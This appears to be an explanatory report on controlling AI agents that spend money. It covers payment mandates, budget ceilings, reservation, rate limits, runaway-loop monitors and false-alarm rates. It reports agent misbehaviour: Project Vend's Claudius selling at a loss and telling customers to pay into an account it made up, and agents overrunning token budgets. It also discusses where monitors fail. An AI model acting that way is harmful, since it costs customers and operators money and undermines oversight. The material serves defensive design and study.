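| "quiet" | None of the standard constraints | Nobody | Whether the room is quiet |

The price rule applies only to the payment made under the mandate, so it does not cover a fee that the hotel collects at the front desk. The execution date controls when the money moves, not which night the guest stays, so the night would have to be specified in the room's product code or in a separate constraint.

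The list of rooms requires product codes, which the agent may not know when the user signs. The agent could search first and ask the user to sign for six particular rooms, which the user could review before leaving. Alternatively, the mandate could permit any room at a list of hotels, which would save the user time but leave more of the choice to the agent. A hotel may require further confirmation if the mandate does not name a specific room.

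Developers can add new constraints to AP2 if they define exactly how to evaluate them. A travel company could replace "quiet" with a guest rating of at least eight out of ten for quietness. Software could then check the rating, though not the noise itself. The merchant evaluates the constraints on the goods, so a hotel selling its own rooms would judge whether they were quiet enough. Hotels whose software did not support the new constraint would have to reject the mandate or bring the user back in.

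### Bad choices inside a valid mandate

AP2's designers accept that an agent may choose badly, and they rely on the constraints to limit the damage. In the hotel example, the mandate caps what the user can pay at $249.99, but a $249 room above a nightclub passes every check.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft studied how well agents choose between competing offers. They built a simulated market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked them for offers, compared the replies and paid. The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and used several commercial models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as smaller open models.

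The best models came close to the optimal outcome for customers, but only when the search tool returned ideal results. Their choices became much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer.

A mandate would not correct this bias. If the first offer comes from a permitted seller and is under the price limit, the mandate allows it, and no AP2 constraint requires the agent to wait for a second offer. The user loses a little on each purchase, and businesses with better but slower offers lose sales. The user's mandate does not protect those businesses, which are not party to it.

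The market was simulated, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current products. A shopping service could reduce it by collecting offers for a fixed time and showing them to the agent in random order, but a merchant or a wallet could not verify from the final cart that the service had done so.

### What other systems record

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) say it clarifies how merchants and consumers intend to automate buying and selling using preset criteria. This resembles an open mandate because the consumer makes the main decision before the agent finds a product.

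According to a draft comparison from the project behind the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for recording the terms of a sale, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol handles the consumer's authorisation, spending limits and what the agent may do. The comparison lists the merchant's terms and dispute resolution as missing from Visa's protocol, Mastercard's system and AP2. It is useful, but it comes from a project that offers to supply the missing parts.

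Mastercard developed its system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. The FIDO Alliance explains that the system combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent, and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The bank or other card issuer signs the identity part, which lasts about a year, according to the Legal Context Protocol. The consumer signs the instructions, including spending limits.

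The consumer must complete a biometric step, such as a fingerprint scan, before the agent can buy anything. A consumer who is present for the purchase also approves the cart. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that when the consumer is absent, the merchant gets enough information to judge whether to ask for further confirmation. This leaves much to the merchant's judgment, and asking takes time and could lose the merchant a sale.

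The Legal Context Protocol instead records which terms applied to the sale. The American Arbitration Association, which settles commercial disputes outside court, runs it with the technology company Integra Ledger. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the agent finds the seller's terms before it pays and that the payment record includes a hash of those terms. If a hotel later claimed that a booking was non-refundable, the guest could use the hash to prove which cancellation policy was in force.

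The draft standard has four levels. At the first, the agent only has to be able to find the terms, and going ahead with the purchase counts as accepting them. The second adds the hash, and the third adds the buyer's signature. The fourth adds details for when something goes wrong, such as how disputes are resolved and the address for returns.

None of these levels requires a person to confirm a purchase. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* recommends human review above a threshold that the buyer sets. In the example in its *Appendix A*, a company lets its agent sign for commitments of up to $10,000. The agent proposes a commitment to spend $25,000 over a year, so the company's software sends the proposal to an employee, who reads the terms and approves it. The software can also refer a purchase for review if a required field is missing, or if the seller or legal jurisdiction is new. But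 the draft protocol allows the reviewer to be a "supervisor agent", so it does not guarantee that a human will review the purchase.

The American Arbitration Association says the protocol does not slow or block a deal, so any halt has to come from the buyer's own software. The payments news site PYMNTS overstates what the protocol does by reporting that it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off.

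The Legal Context Protocol warns sellers that a signature alone may not prove that an agent had authority to make a deal.

### Permitted purchases that add up

An agent can stay within every limit a user approved and still buy something the user did not want. PYMNTS gives the example of a person who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges. Each choice fits the budget, but the user approved only the total. Some retailers, including Target, already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

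AP2 offers a partial answer through its budget constraint, which would keep the whole holiday under $3,000 if the agent paid for everything under one payment mandate. The trouble is that the items check cannot yet spread one checkout mandate over several carts. A flight from an airline and a room from a hotel would normally be separate carts. The user therefore has two options, and neither is very good:

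- **One mandate without an item list.** The budget covers all the purchases, but the agent can buy anything the permitted merchants sell.
- **A separate mandate for each part of the trip.** The items check controls what the agent buys, but each budget covers only its own mandate.

With separate mandates, the user could keep to $3,000 by dividing the money in advance, say $1,400 for flights, $1,200 for the hotel and $400 for the rest. But the agent could not use money saved on flights for a better hotel. Dividing the money would also not prevent the non-refundable fare, because AP2 has no standard constraint for refund terms.

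Splitting purchases causes a similar problem for thresholds. In the Legal Context Protocol's example, three commitments of $9,000 would each fall below the $10,000 limit, although together they exceed the $25,000 that needed approval. The buyer's policy would have to count them together. The draft does address cumulative spending with a monthly cap for recurring plans, but each buyer has to decide what to count.

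Another answer is to keep the user informed. AP2's designers recommend that shopping agents let users see and manage their active mandates and send notifications even when acting on their own. A notification after the flight purchase could let the user stop the hotel booking. But if the fare was non-refundable, it would come too late to change the flight, so it is more useful to ask the user to confirm before the first purchase that commits them to the rest.

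Mastercard expects people to give agents more authority gradually. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), the company's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, argues that consumers will gain confidence through use. Letting an agent buy shoes is a sensible way to learn whether it understands someone's taste, but it reveals less about how the agent would book a holiday, where the purchases depend on one another and the first may be impossible to cancel.

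### Which systems are live

By late 2026, these systems were mostly specifications and early software. AP2 had a published specification and working sample agents, but the samples used mock payment providers and moved no real money. Its documentation still described purchases fully delegated to agents as a near-future use. FIDO's working groups have taken over developing AP2.

Mastercard has published the Verifiable Intent specification and an initial reference implementation, a working example that other developers can copy. The project's own description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, lists it as a draft, version 0.1. When Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reported that it would become part of Agent Pay, the company's payment product for agents, "in the coming months".

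*Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by the industry vendor ATXP, reports that Mastercard and the bank Santander completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March 2026. The post credits the Verifiable Intent system with making the payment trustworthy. One payment reported by a vendor is weak evidence that the system is in regular use.

The Legal Context Protocol launched on 24 June 2026 with a specification, a reference implementation and integration examples (American Arbitration Association, *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Its founding contributors include Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair, though they may not yet use it for sales.

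Visa has published its framework, but that does not show how many merchants follow it. The card networks have a commercial reason to want their own rules adopted. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in November that Visa and Mastercard were competing to control how agents get permission to pay business invoices.

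## Ceilings on money, computation and number of actions

A mandate limits what an agent may spend in shops, but the agent also costs money to run. Operators usually pay a model's provider by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, so the bill grows as long as the agent keeps working. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification in late 2025. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The engineers had set no budget or stop condition.

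A resource ceiling is a hard maximum on money, computation, time or number of actions. Enforcing it doesn't require judging whether a particular action is sensible, so it still works when the agent's judgement is poor or its list of permitted actions has a gap.

### A budget for each resource

Ye and Tan put an agent's limits in a contract, which also lists its tools and defines what counts as success. The contract gives each resource *i* a budget *b*ᵢ. Software outside the model records *c*ᵢ(*t*), the amount the agent has used by time *t*. The agent is within its limits as long as

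*c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every resource *i*

A contract might allow an agent 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of work and $5 of outside spending. It also sets a time limit. The software halts the agent as soon as it exhausts any one budget or reaches the time limit. Each resource needs its own budget because an agent can use a lot of one and little of another. A token budget does not limit payments, for example, because an agent can order a $5,000 payment with a few hundred tokens.

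One number shows how close the agent is to stopping:

utilisation = the largest of (elapsed time ÷ τ) and (*c*ᵢ ÷ *b*ᵢ) for each resource

If an agent has used 30% of its time, 40% of its tokens and 85% of its money, its utilisation is 85%, the highest of the three. An operator could set a warning at 80%.

The software can also show the model how much of its budget remains, which may lead it to use the rest more sparingly. Ye and Tan treat this as a soft measure because earlier research found that models often exceed tight budgets stated in a prompt, so only halting the agent enforces a hard limit.

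### Dividing a budget among agents

When an agent hands part of its work to sub-agents, it also passes on part of its own ceiling, called a delegated budget. Ye and Tan require these budgets to obey a conservation rule. If the parent has *B* and gives its sub-agents *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, then

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

The same rule applies if a sub-agent delegates again, so adding agents never increases the total budget. Permissions also narrow on delegation, but two sub-agents can share a permission, such as issuing refunds, while $40 allotted to one is no longer available to the other.

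Ye and Tan suggest that a parent agent hold back 10–15% of its budget for coordination and surprises. The parent can divide the rest among its sub-agents equally, in proportion to how hard each task looks, or according to what they request, up to a cap. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused budget goes into a common pool with the reserve. For example, a parent with $100 might keep $10 and hand out $40, $30 and $20. If the first sub-agent finishes after spending $25, its unused $15 raises the pool from $10 to $25, and the parent can give some of that to a sub-agent that is running short.

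### What four experiments found

Ye and Tan tested the contracts with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

| Experiment | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 70 programming problems, with 50,000 tokens and three rounds, or with no token limit and six rounds | 90% fewer tokens under the contract; 52.9% solved, compared with 60.0% |
| Research | 50 topics, each covered by three agents sharing 100,000 tokens | The delegated budgets never exceeded the total |
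| Crisis messages | 24 urgent scenarios, with or without a quality target and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens and similar quality; one agent without limits never submitted an answer |
| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles, with 30, 60 or 90 seconds and increasing amounts of reasoning | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |

The 90% saving in the code review must have come from the lower limit on rounds and from telling the agents their budgets in the prompts, not from the token ceiling. The average run under a contract used 3,461 tokens, and the reported variance is too small for even one of the 70 runs to have reached the ceiling of 50,000. The contracts did eliminate runs with extremely high token use, and the variance in token use fell by a factor of 525. Ye and Tan found no statistically significant drop in the success rate, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of seven percentage points.

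The logic puzzles show the drawback of tight limits more clearly. At the strictest setting, the agent ran out of time on 26% of them.

In the research experiment, the conservation rule held for the budgets that the parent handed out, but not for the tokens the agents actually used. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. This happened because, as Ye and Tan acknowledge, the software can measure a model call's token use only after the call ends. A single large call can therefore exceed the ceiling, and the software can only block the next one. Even a 15% reserve on the group's 100,000 tokens would have been 15,000 tokens, too few to cover this overrun of 16,000.

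### Two agents and the last $25

Counting afterwards has another weakness when several agents share a budget. Suppose $25 remains and two sub-agents each want to spend $20.

| Step | Counting afterwards | Reserving beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks to spend $20 | The software reads $25 and agrees | The software sets aside $20, which leaves $5 |
| Agent B asks to spend $20 | The software still reads $25 and agrees | The software reads $5 and refuses |
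| The payments go through | The agents spend $40, passing the ceiling by $15 | Agent A spends $20, and $5 remains |

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which step happens first. Both agents asked for an amount that the budget appeared to cover. The overshoot grows with the number of agents. If ten agents see $25 remaining at the same moment and each spends all of it, they exceed the ceiling by $225.

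Reservation prevents this by deducting an estimated cost *e* before the action starts. The action may go ahead only if

spent + reserved + *e* ≤ *B*

The check and the deduction have to be a single step that no other request can interrupt. After the action, the software records the real cost and releases the rest of the reservation. As long as no action costs more than its estimate, total spending cannot exceed *B*. Brokers similarly check a client's order against the client's limits before sending it to an exchange.

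For a purchase at a fixed price, the estimate is the price. For a model call, the software calculates the estimate from the length of the text it is about to send and the maximum reply length the operator allows.

Giving each agent its own part of the budget also prevents the race. But if the two agents got $12.50 each, neither could make a $20 purchase.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns, dating from 2023 to early 2026, from 21 open-source agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and either offered some kind of budget setting or had a fault report with overspending in its title. Khan searched the projects' fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of those 110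 reports, 63 were the confirmed overruns, and the other 47 were mostly requests for a budget feature or acknowledgements by developers that one was missing or broken.

Khan looked for projects and reports with signs of overspending, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but can't be used to estimate how common it is, and Khan gives no such estimate. A further search of 20 popular projects, chosen without budget keywords, found possible cases in 12, but only one person classified those reports.

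A second person independently sorted the reports for the main catalogue into fixed faults, unfixed faults, developers' statements and feature requests. The two raters' agreement was 0.837 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping, so this score does not directly test it.

Agreement on the type of failure was only moderate, at 0.44, so the counts for each type are rough. The largest groups among the 110 cases were:

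- **Retry loops (27):** an agent keeps repeating a step that fails.
- **Poor cost reporting (22):** the operator cannot see correctly what the agent is spending.
- **Growing context (13):** the agent sends the model more and more text with each call.
- **Growing storage (13):** the data that the system stores keeps increasing.
- **No overall budget (12):** the framework has no working limit on total spending.
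- **Delegation (11):** several sub-agents spend from the same budget.

One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another user spent $235 on Claude Code in four days. In one project, a component that monitored an agent used up to two million tokens in a single model call. Counting tokens after the call could not have prevented that expense.

### Testing reservation

Khan also wrote software that reserves money before each model call and compared it with five existing set-ups. In the test, an agent had to retry a failing step under a ceiling of two cents. All five existing set-ups exceeded the ceiling in all 30 runs, while Khan's software exceeded it in none.

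The comparison put the existing set-ups at a disadvantage. Three of them limited the number of steps and could not enforce a limit on money. The other two tracked money but checked it only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. The 30 runs amount to little more than one observation, because Khan had set the model to give its most predictable output and the runs were nearly identical. Better evidence comes from 160 runs with more varied output, in which Khan's software never exceeded the ceiling.

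A second test reproduced the race between sub-agents, again with 30 runs for each version. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. Without reservation, all three calls passed the check and the agents spent 69 units in every run, whereas with reservation they never spent more than 60.

Reservation also blocked work that the budget could have covered. Each call was estimated at 31 units, so the 60-unit budget allowed only one, although two would have cost 46. When Khan divided the 60 units into three budgets of 20, none covered the estimate and no agent ran. With 100 units to divide, all three agents ran and stayed within the ceiling.

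The benefit comes from checking before the call, which simple software can do. A four-line counter using the same estimates did equally well with a single agent, as did Ye and Tan's software when Khan ran it with a check before each call. Khan's own version mainly protects against programmers' mistakes. It uses Rust, a programming language in which none of the 21 projects is written. In Rust, a value can have only one owner, so a program that tries to spend the same budget twice does not compile.

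### Cautious estimates and hidden costs

Khan's standard method reserves four to six times what the calls cost. A company whose agents spend $500 a day might have to reserve $3,000. If it pays the provider in advance, it cannot use that money for anything else. If it pays afterwards, the reservation is only bookkeeping, although it can still cause refusals. In a small trial with a five-cent ceiling, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 with about a cent left. Asking the provider to count the tokens first makes the estimate almost exact but adds one to two seconds to each call.

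Reservation is less reliable for models that reason before they answer, as many leading models now do. Providers charge for this reasoning even though the user does not see it, and it can take five to 50 times as many tokens as the visible answer. An operator's limit on the length of the reply may not cover it, so a call can cost more than estimated. Khan advises operators to rely first on the provider's limit on reasoning and to use reservation as a backup.

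The ceiling also depends on accurate reports of spending. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what it charged, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the ceiling. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded it, by an average of 138%. The software could not detect the underreporting from the provider's reports. Comparing its records with the real bill after every three calls reduced the average overshoot to 23%.

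### Limits on the rate of actions

An agent with a ceiling on its total spending could still spend the full amount within seconds. A rate limit spreads out its actions, which reduces how much it can lose before someone stops it.

The usual method is the token bucket, whose "tokens" are permits to act and have nothing to do with fragments of text. The bucket holds at most *b* permits. Each action uses one, and the software adds *r* new permits a minute until the bucket is full again. An agent that finds the bucket empty has to wait. The most it can do in *T* minutes is to use up a full bucket and then every new permit as it arrives:

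number of actions ≤ *b* + *rT*

With a bucket of ten permits and two new permits a minute, an agent can make 10 + 2 × 60 = 130 payments in an hour. If the operator caps each payment at $50, the agent can spend $6,500 in that hour and $144,500 over a full day, in 2,890 payments. Because a rate limit and a cap per payment still allow totals this large, the operator also needs to cap total spending.

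*AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends layered budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. Operators should check these budgets before a call instead of sending an alert afterwards. The cycle budget stops a runaway loop, the task budget stops a request that has grown too large, and the daily budget limits sustained heavy use. As the daily budget runs low, the software should slow the agents down before stopping them, to avoid a sudden shutdown. AWS also recommends a review before anyone gives an agent an expensive new tool. AWS sells the products that apply these limits and gives no measurements of how well they work.

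### Many agents with one owner

If an owner runs 20 agents and each has its own bucket, together they can make 20 × 130 = 2,600 payments in an hour, worth $130,000. An agent that can create sub-agents could avoid waiting altogether, because each new sub-agent would start with ten permits.

The conservation rule solves this if the owner applies it to rates as well as money. The sub-agents' buckets must together hold no more than *b*, and their refill rates must add up to no more than *r*. The sub-agents' combined actions then stay within *b* + *rT*, however many sub-agents there are. The owner could instead have all the agents draw on one bucket, as long as checking for a permit and using it are a single step, so that two agents can't use the same permit.

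These methods work for an owner who knows which agents are theirs. A shop or bank can apply a limit per owner only if it can tell which agents belong to the same owner.

### Limits on repeated attempts

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, study agents that keep trying until a separate check accepts their work. A job consists of several steps, and each step *v* has a maximum number of attempts, *m*ᵥ. This alone would limit the total, but a later step may fail because of a mistake in an earlier one. The software can then send the work back for repair, and the steps it repeats get their full number of attempts again. The paper proves that

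total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) × (sum of *m*ᵥ over all steps)

where *R* is the maximum number of repairs in the whole job. If three steps allow three, four and five attempts and the job allows two repairs, the agent can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. The operator can work this out before starting the job.

The proof requires one repair count for the whole job. If each step had its own, two steps could send work back to each other forever while each still appeared to have repairs left. The proof also assumes that every attempt ends, and it limits the number of attempts but not the resources each one uses.

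A second rule reduces waste by stopping an agent after a set number of consecutive attempts that change nothing. In four test runs with a limit of three such attempts, the agent stopped exactly when the formula predicted, leaving between three and seven of its ten permitted attempts unused.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a job ends within its declared time limit plus the time allowed for one check. They let a check run past the limit because an incomplete check produces no result. In their software, a check may take as long as the job's time limit, so a job with a one-hour limit could last two hours.

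After completing their proofs, they discovered that their software did not enforce the time limit properly. All 69 of their example jobs declared a limit, but the software checked it only before each attempt. One job with a 120-second limit spent over 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

Fixing this showed that the time limits were also too short. Of the 69 jobs, 65 allowed 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts, or six seconds per attempt, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt. The tests had missed both problems because they used a demonstration program that finished in 0.4 seconds. The new limits allow 90 seconds per attempt, plus a short time for a stopped agent to record what it has done.

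Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest checking any declared limit by deleting the code that enforces it and seeing whether a test fails. If none does, the tests don't check that the limit works.

### A shop with a small purse

Ceilings can limit losses from bad judgement as well as from endless loops. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, let customers talk it into discounts, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

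Claudius could not have lost much more than its original $1,000 unless someone gave it credit or more money. With the same judgement and $100,000 to spend, it could have lost far more.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described later that year, Claudius used newer models, had better tools for tracking costs and stock, and had a second agent as its manager. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it rejected them, so a fixed budget is a more dependable limit than another agent's approval.

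### Harm that costs the agent nothing

A ceiling limits only the quantity it applies to, so an agent can stay under it and still cost other people money. During the first phase, Claudius for a time told customers to send their payments to an account that it had made up. Anyone who did so could have lost money, even though the shop would have spent nothing. Similarly, when a bank's agent blocks a customer's card, the bank pays very little for computation, however much the block costs the customer.

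Limiting the number of actions helps a little. A bank could let its agent block no more than 20 cards an hour, so that a fault would not shut out thousands of customers. But this limit doesn't distinguish between a customer who has another card and one who is stranded abroad. If *N* is the maximum number of actions and *h* is the most harm one action can do, the total harm is at most *N* × *h*. The operator can set *h* for payments by capping the amount of each one, but nobody can set a maximum in advance for the harm from a blocked card or a leaked letter.

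A ceiling can also move a loss from the principal to an outsider. Suppose a shop gives its agent $5,000 a month for refunds and the money runs out on the 20th. Customers with valid claims would then get nothing until the next month, while the shop stayed within its budget. The ceiling also wouldn't stop the agent from wrongly refusing refunds, because a refusal spends nothing. The shop could at least have the software pass claims to an employee once the money runs out, instead of letting the agent refuse them.

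## Detecting and stopping runaway behaviour

Runaway behaviour occurs when an agent repeats or escalates actions beyond what its task needs, until something outside it intervenes. A limit stops the agent only after it has used up its allowance. If an agent with a $6,000 daily limit starts paying the same invoice repeatedly, it can lose the full $6,000 before the limit stops it. A monitor is software that tries to detect runaway behaviour earlier. A stop function then halts the agent and cancels or freezes its pending actions.

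Developers can find some of these faults before an agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches an agent's code for loops that can repeat costly steps without an effective limit. The tool scanned 6,549 projects and reported 74 possible faults, of which the researchers confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The main agent frameworks offer limits on the number of turns, but developers can leave them out, set them badly or put them where they do not cover the loop. In one project, a "break" command ended only an inner loop, and the outer loop continued for as long as the model's responses included web search requests. The tool cannot detect an agent that makes no progress even though its code is sound, so operators also need to monitor agents while they run.

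### Signals a monitor can use

| Signal | How software measures it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | Actions per minute, compared with the usual number | Harm at a normal pace, such as one large transfer to the wrong account |
| Repetition without progress | Identical calls, or several steps that change nothing | Loops in which each call is slightly different |
| Slope of spending | Dollars per minute, compared with the usual amount | Slow losses, and harm that costs the agent nothing |
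| New counterparties | Payments or messages to someone not in the records | Paying a regular supplier twice |
| Departure from the declared task | A rule or a second model compares each action with the task | Mistakes that fit the task, such as refunding the wrong customer |

Repetition is the easiest signal to define exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) computes a hash of each action *a*, including its inputs. It reports a loop if two actions, at steps *i* and *j*, have the same hash and are at most *W* steps apart:

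hash(*a*ᵢ) = hash(*a*ⱼ) and 0 < *j* − *i* ≤ *W*

Taken literally, this rule would flag an agent that checks twice whether a parcel has arrived. The guide also suggests flagging a call only after it has appeared a set number of times. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) checks its 20 most recent calls for repeats of the same call and, according to its developers, detects stuck loops within three repetitions. Its older safeguards counted any repeated use of the same type of tool, so reading several different files could look like a loop.

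Comparing hashes does not detect an agent that keeps sending a customer the same request in new words. To detect that, the monitor has to track progress, such as the number of invoices still unpaid.

Most of these signals also need a record of normal behaviour, which goes out of date. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector became less accurate after the agent changed, and recovered once the researchers recalibrated it on the new agent's normal runs. An operator who gives an agent a new model or tool should therefore expect to recalibrate its monitor. Even without such a change, an alarm calibrated on ordinary days could go off on a shop's busiest day of the year.

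### Single actions and sequences

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital agent that speeds up several patients' discharges. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it has a good reason for each decision, but together the decisions break a rule about how long the hospital must observe patients.

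If a rule limits the total of an agent's actions, ordinary code can keep a running count and compare it with the limit. Otherwise, developers can have a second model read all the agent's actions so far and judge where they are heading. A second model is more flexible than a fixed rule but less predictable.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as monitors on 1,139 simulated agent runs. Each run had a first warning sign and a later step that would cause irreversible harm, and the monitor was supposed to stop the agent between the two. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped the agent in time and named the right type of risk in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models stopped the agent before any warning sign in 46.6% of runs and too late in under 1%. Smaller models often reacted to words such as "payment" and "transfer", while larger ones were more likely to wait for a real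 warning, such as a name that did not match the account.

Every run in the test contained a hazard, so the results do not show how often these monitors would interrupt harmless work. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have better timing.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested a model and a set of 847 fixed text patterns as monitors on 216 generated runs of coding agents. Half of the runs contained a violation. The patterns flagged 86% of the runs with violations, but the timing of the alarms was no better than chance, and most came before the agent had done anything wrong. The model flagged 95.4% of the runs with violations. Of those alarms, 89% came within three steps of the first violation, but an agent that makes bank transfers could make three transfers in that time.

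### The loss before a stop

An agent that takes *r* harmful actions a minute will take *r* × *t* of them in *t* minutes. If each causes harm *h*, the loss is *r* × *h* × *t*. The agent continues until the monitor detects the problem, after *t*_d minutes, and the stop takes effect, after another *t*_s minutes. If *C* is the amount left under a total ceiling, then

loss before the stop = min(*C*, *r* × *h* × (*t*_d + *t*_s))

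Suppose an agent makes two wrong payments of $50 a minute. Detection takes ten minutes and stopping takes five, so the loss is 2 × $50 × 15 = $1,500. Changing one part of the example at a time shows what each control contributes:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Software freezes payments as soon as it detects the problem | 2 × $50 × 10 = $1,000 |
| Software freezes payments after three identical ones | 3 × $50 = $150 |
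| Only $800 remains under the total ceiling | $800 |
| The agent doubles its rate every five minutes | $500 + $1,000 + $2,000 = $3,500 |

A rate limit controls *r*, which prevents the escalation in the last row. A cap on each payment controls *h*. The monitor and the stop function reduce the time, and the ceiling limits the loss if they fail.

The time it takes to stop an agent often depends on how quickly a person responds. If the alert arrives at 2 a.m. and an employee acts on it at 8, the stop takes six hours instead of five minutes, and the loss without a ceiling is 2 × $50 × 370 = $37,000. Software that freezes payments automatically avoids this delay, but it also freezes them after every false alarm.

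### The false-alarm problem

False alarms can greatly outnumber true ones even if a monitor is very accurate. Suppose one session in 10,000 runs out of control, and a monitor catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million sessions:

- 100 run out of control, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

That is 101 false alarms for each true one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula. If π is the share of sessions that are bad, *Se* is the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches, and *Sp* is the share of normal sessions that it correctly leaves alone, then

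share of alarms that are true = π · *Se* ÷ (π · *Se* + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*))

In this example, just under 1% of alarms are true. For half of them to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one normal session in 10,000.

Published scores can understate how often a detector's alerts would be false in real use, because tests contain far more failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 97–99% of the detector's alerts were correct, but 87% of the test runs were failures. The paper warns that at realistic failure rates most alerts would be false.

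The monitor that Felicia and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 5.6% of good runs. They calculated that 60% of its alarms would be true if 8.1% of runs were bad. If one run in 10,000 were bad, it would raise about 590 false alarms for each true one.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for attacks on agents. One detector raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one when 2% of runs were attacks, and the paper's formula implies about 250 when 0.1% are. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alarms were true when the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were when the harmless runs resembled attacks.

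A monitor that checks every action has many chances to be wrong in one session. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of actions, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a session of 23 harmless actions has a 69% chance of at least one false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) calculated the same figure for its own test sessions, but the monitor flagged only 59% of them because false alarms tended to occur in the same sessions. An operator who plans to halt whole sessions therefore needs to measure false alarms per session, not per action.

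A company can set its monitor's alert threshold according to how many alerts its staff can review. If it runs 10,000 sessions a day and has time to review 50 alerts, it can accept a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. It can then measure how many runaway sessions the monitor catches at that threshold and rely on ceilings to limit the damage from those it misses.

### Graded responses

An alarm can trigger a mild response when the evidence is weak and a more disruptive one, such as ending the session, when it is stronger.

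| Response | What happens | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Software makes the agent wait between actions | A short delay |
| Hold for approval | The suspicious action waits for a person, while other work continues | A longer delay and the reviewer's time |
| Freeze | The enforcement point refuses all actions with outside effects but saves the work so far | All work stops, and the agent may miss a deadline |
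| Terminate | Software ends the session and cancels the agent's access | Lost work, and possibly a clean-up |

The false-alarm rate helps determine which response makes sense. Suppose an immediate response would prevent the whole $1,500 loss, but there are 101 false alarms for each true one. The response is worthwhile only if each false alarm costs less than about $15 ($1,500 ÷ 101). Delaying a few payments might cost less than that, but cancelling a customer's half-finished booking probably would not. The calculation should include costs to outsiders, which the operator may not notice.

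A still milder response is to send the model a message telling it to finish. *RADAgent* (2026) did this with an agent that processes genetic data and tended to repeat a call after completing its task. The message ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached its limit on calls. A model can ignore this message, as it can any prompt, so the system still needs a hard limit.

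Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, uses a model to review actions that its fixed rules do not already allow. The reviewer blocks about 4% of these actions and sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can try a safer approach before the user is interrupted. In about 7% of chats that use this reviewer, the user is interrupted at least once. These are Cursor's own figures, and they do not measure how many harmful actions the reviewer missed.

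### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent does not stop everything it has started. A trading agent's open orders can remain at the exchange and execute after the agent has shut down. An agent booking a trip may be stopped after it has bought the flight but before it has booked the hotel. Sub-agents may keep working, and a signed mandate may stay valid until it expires.

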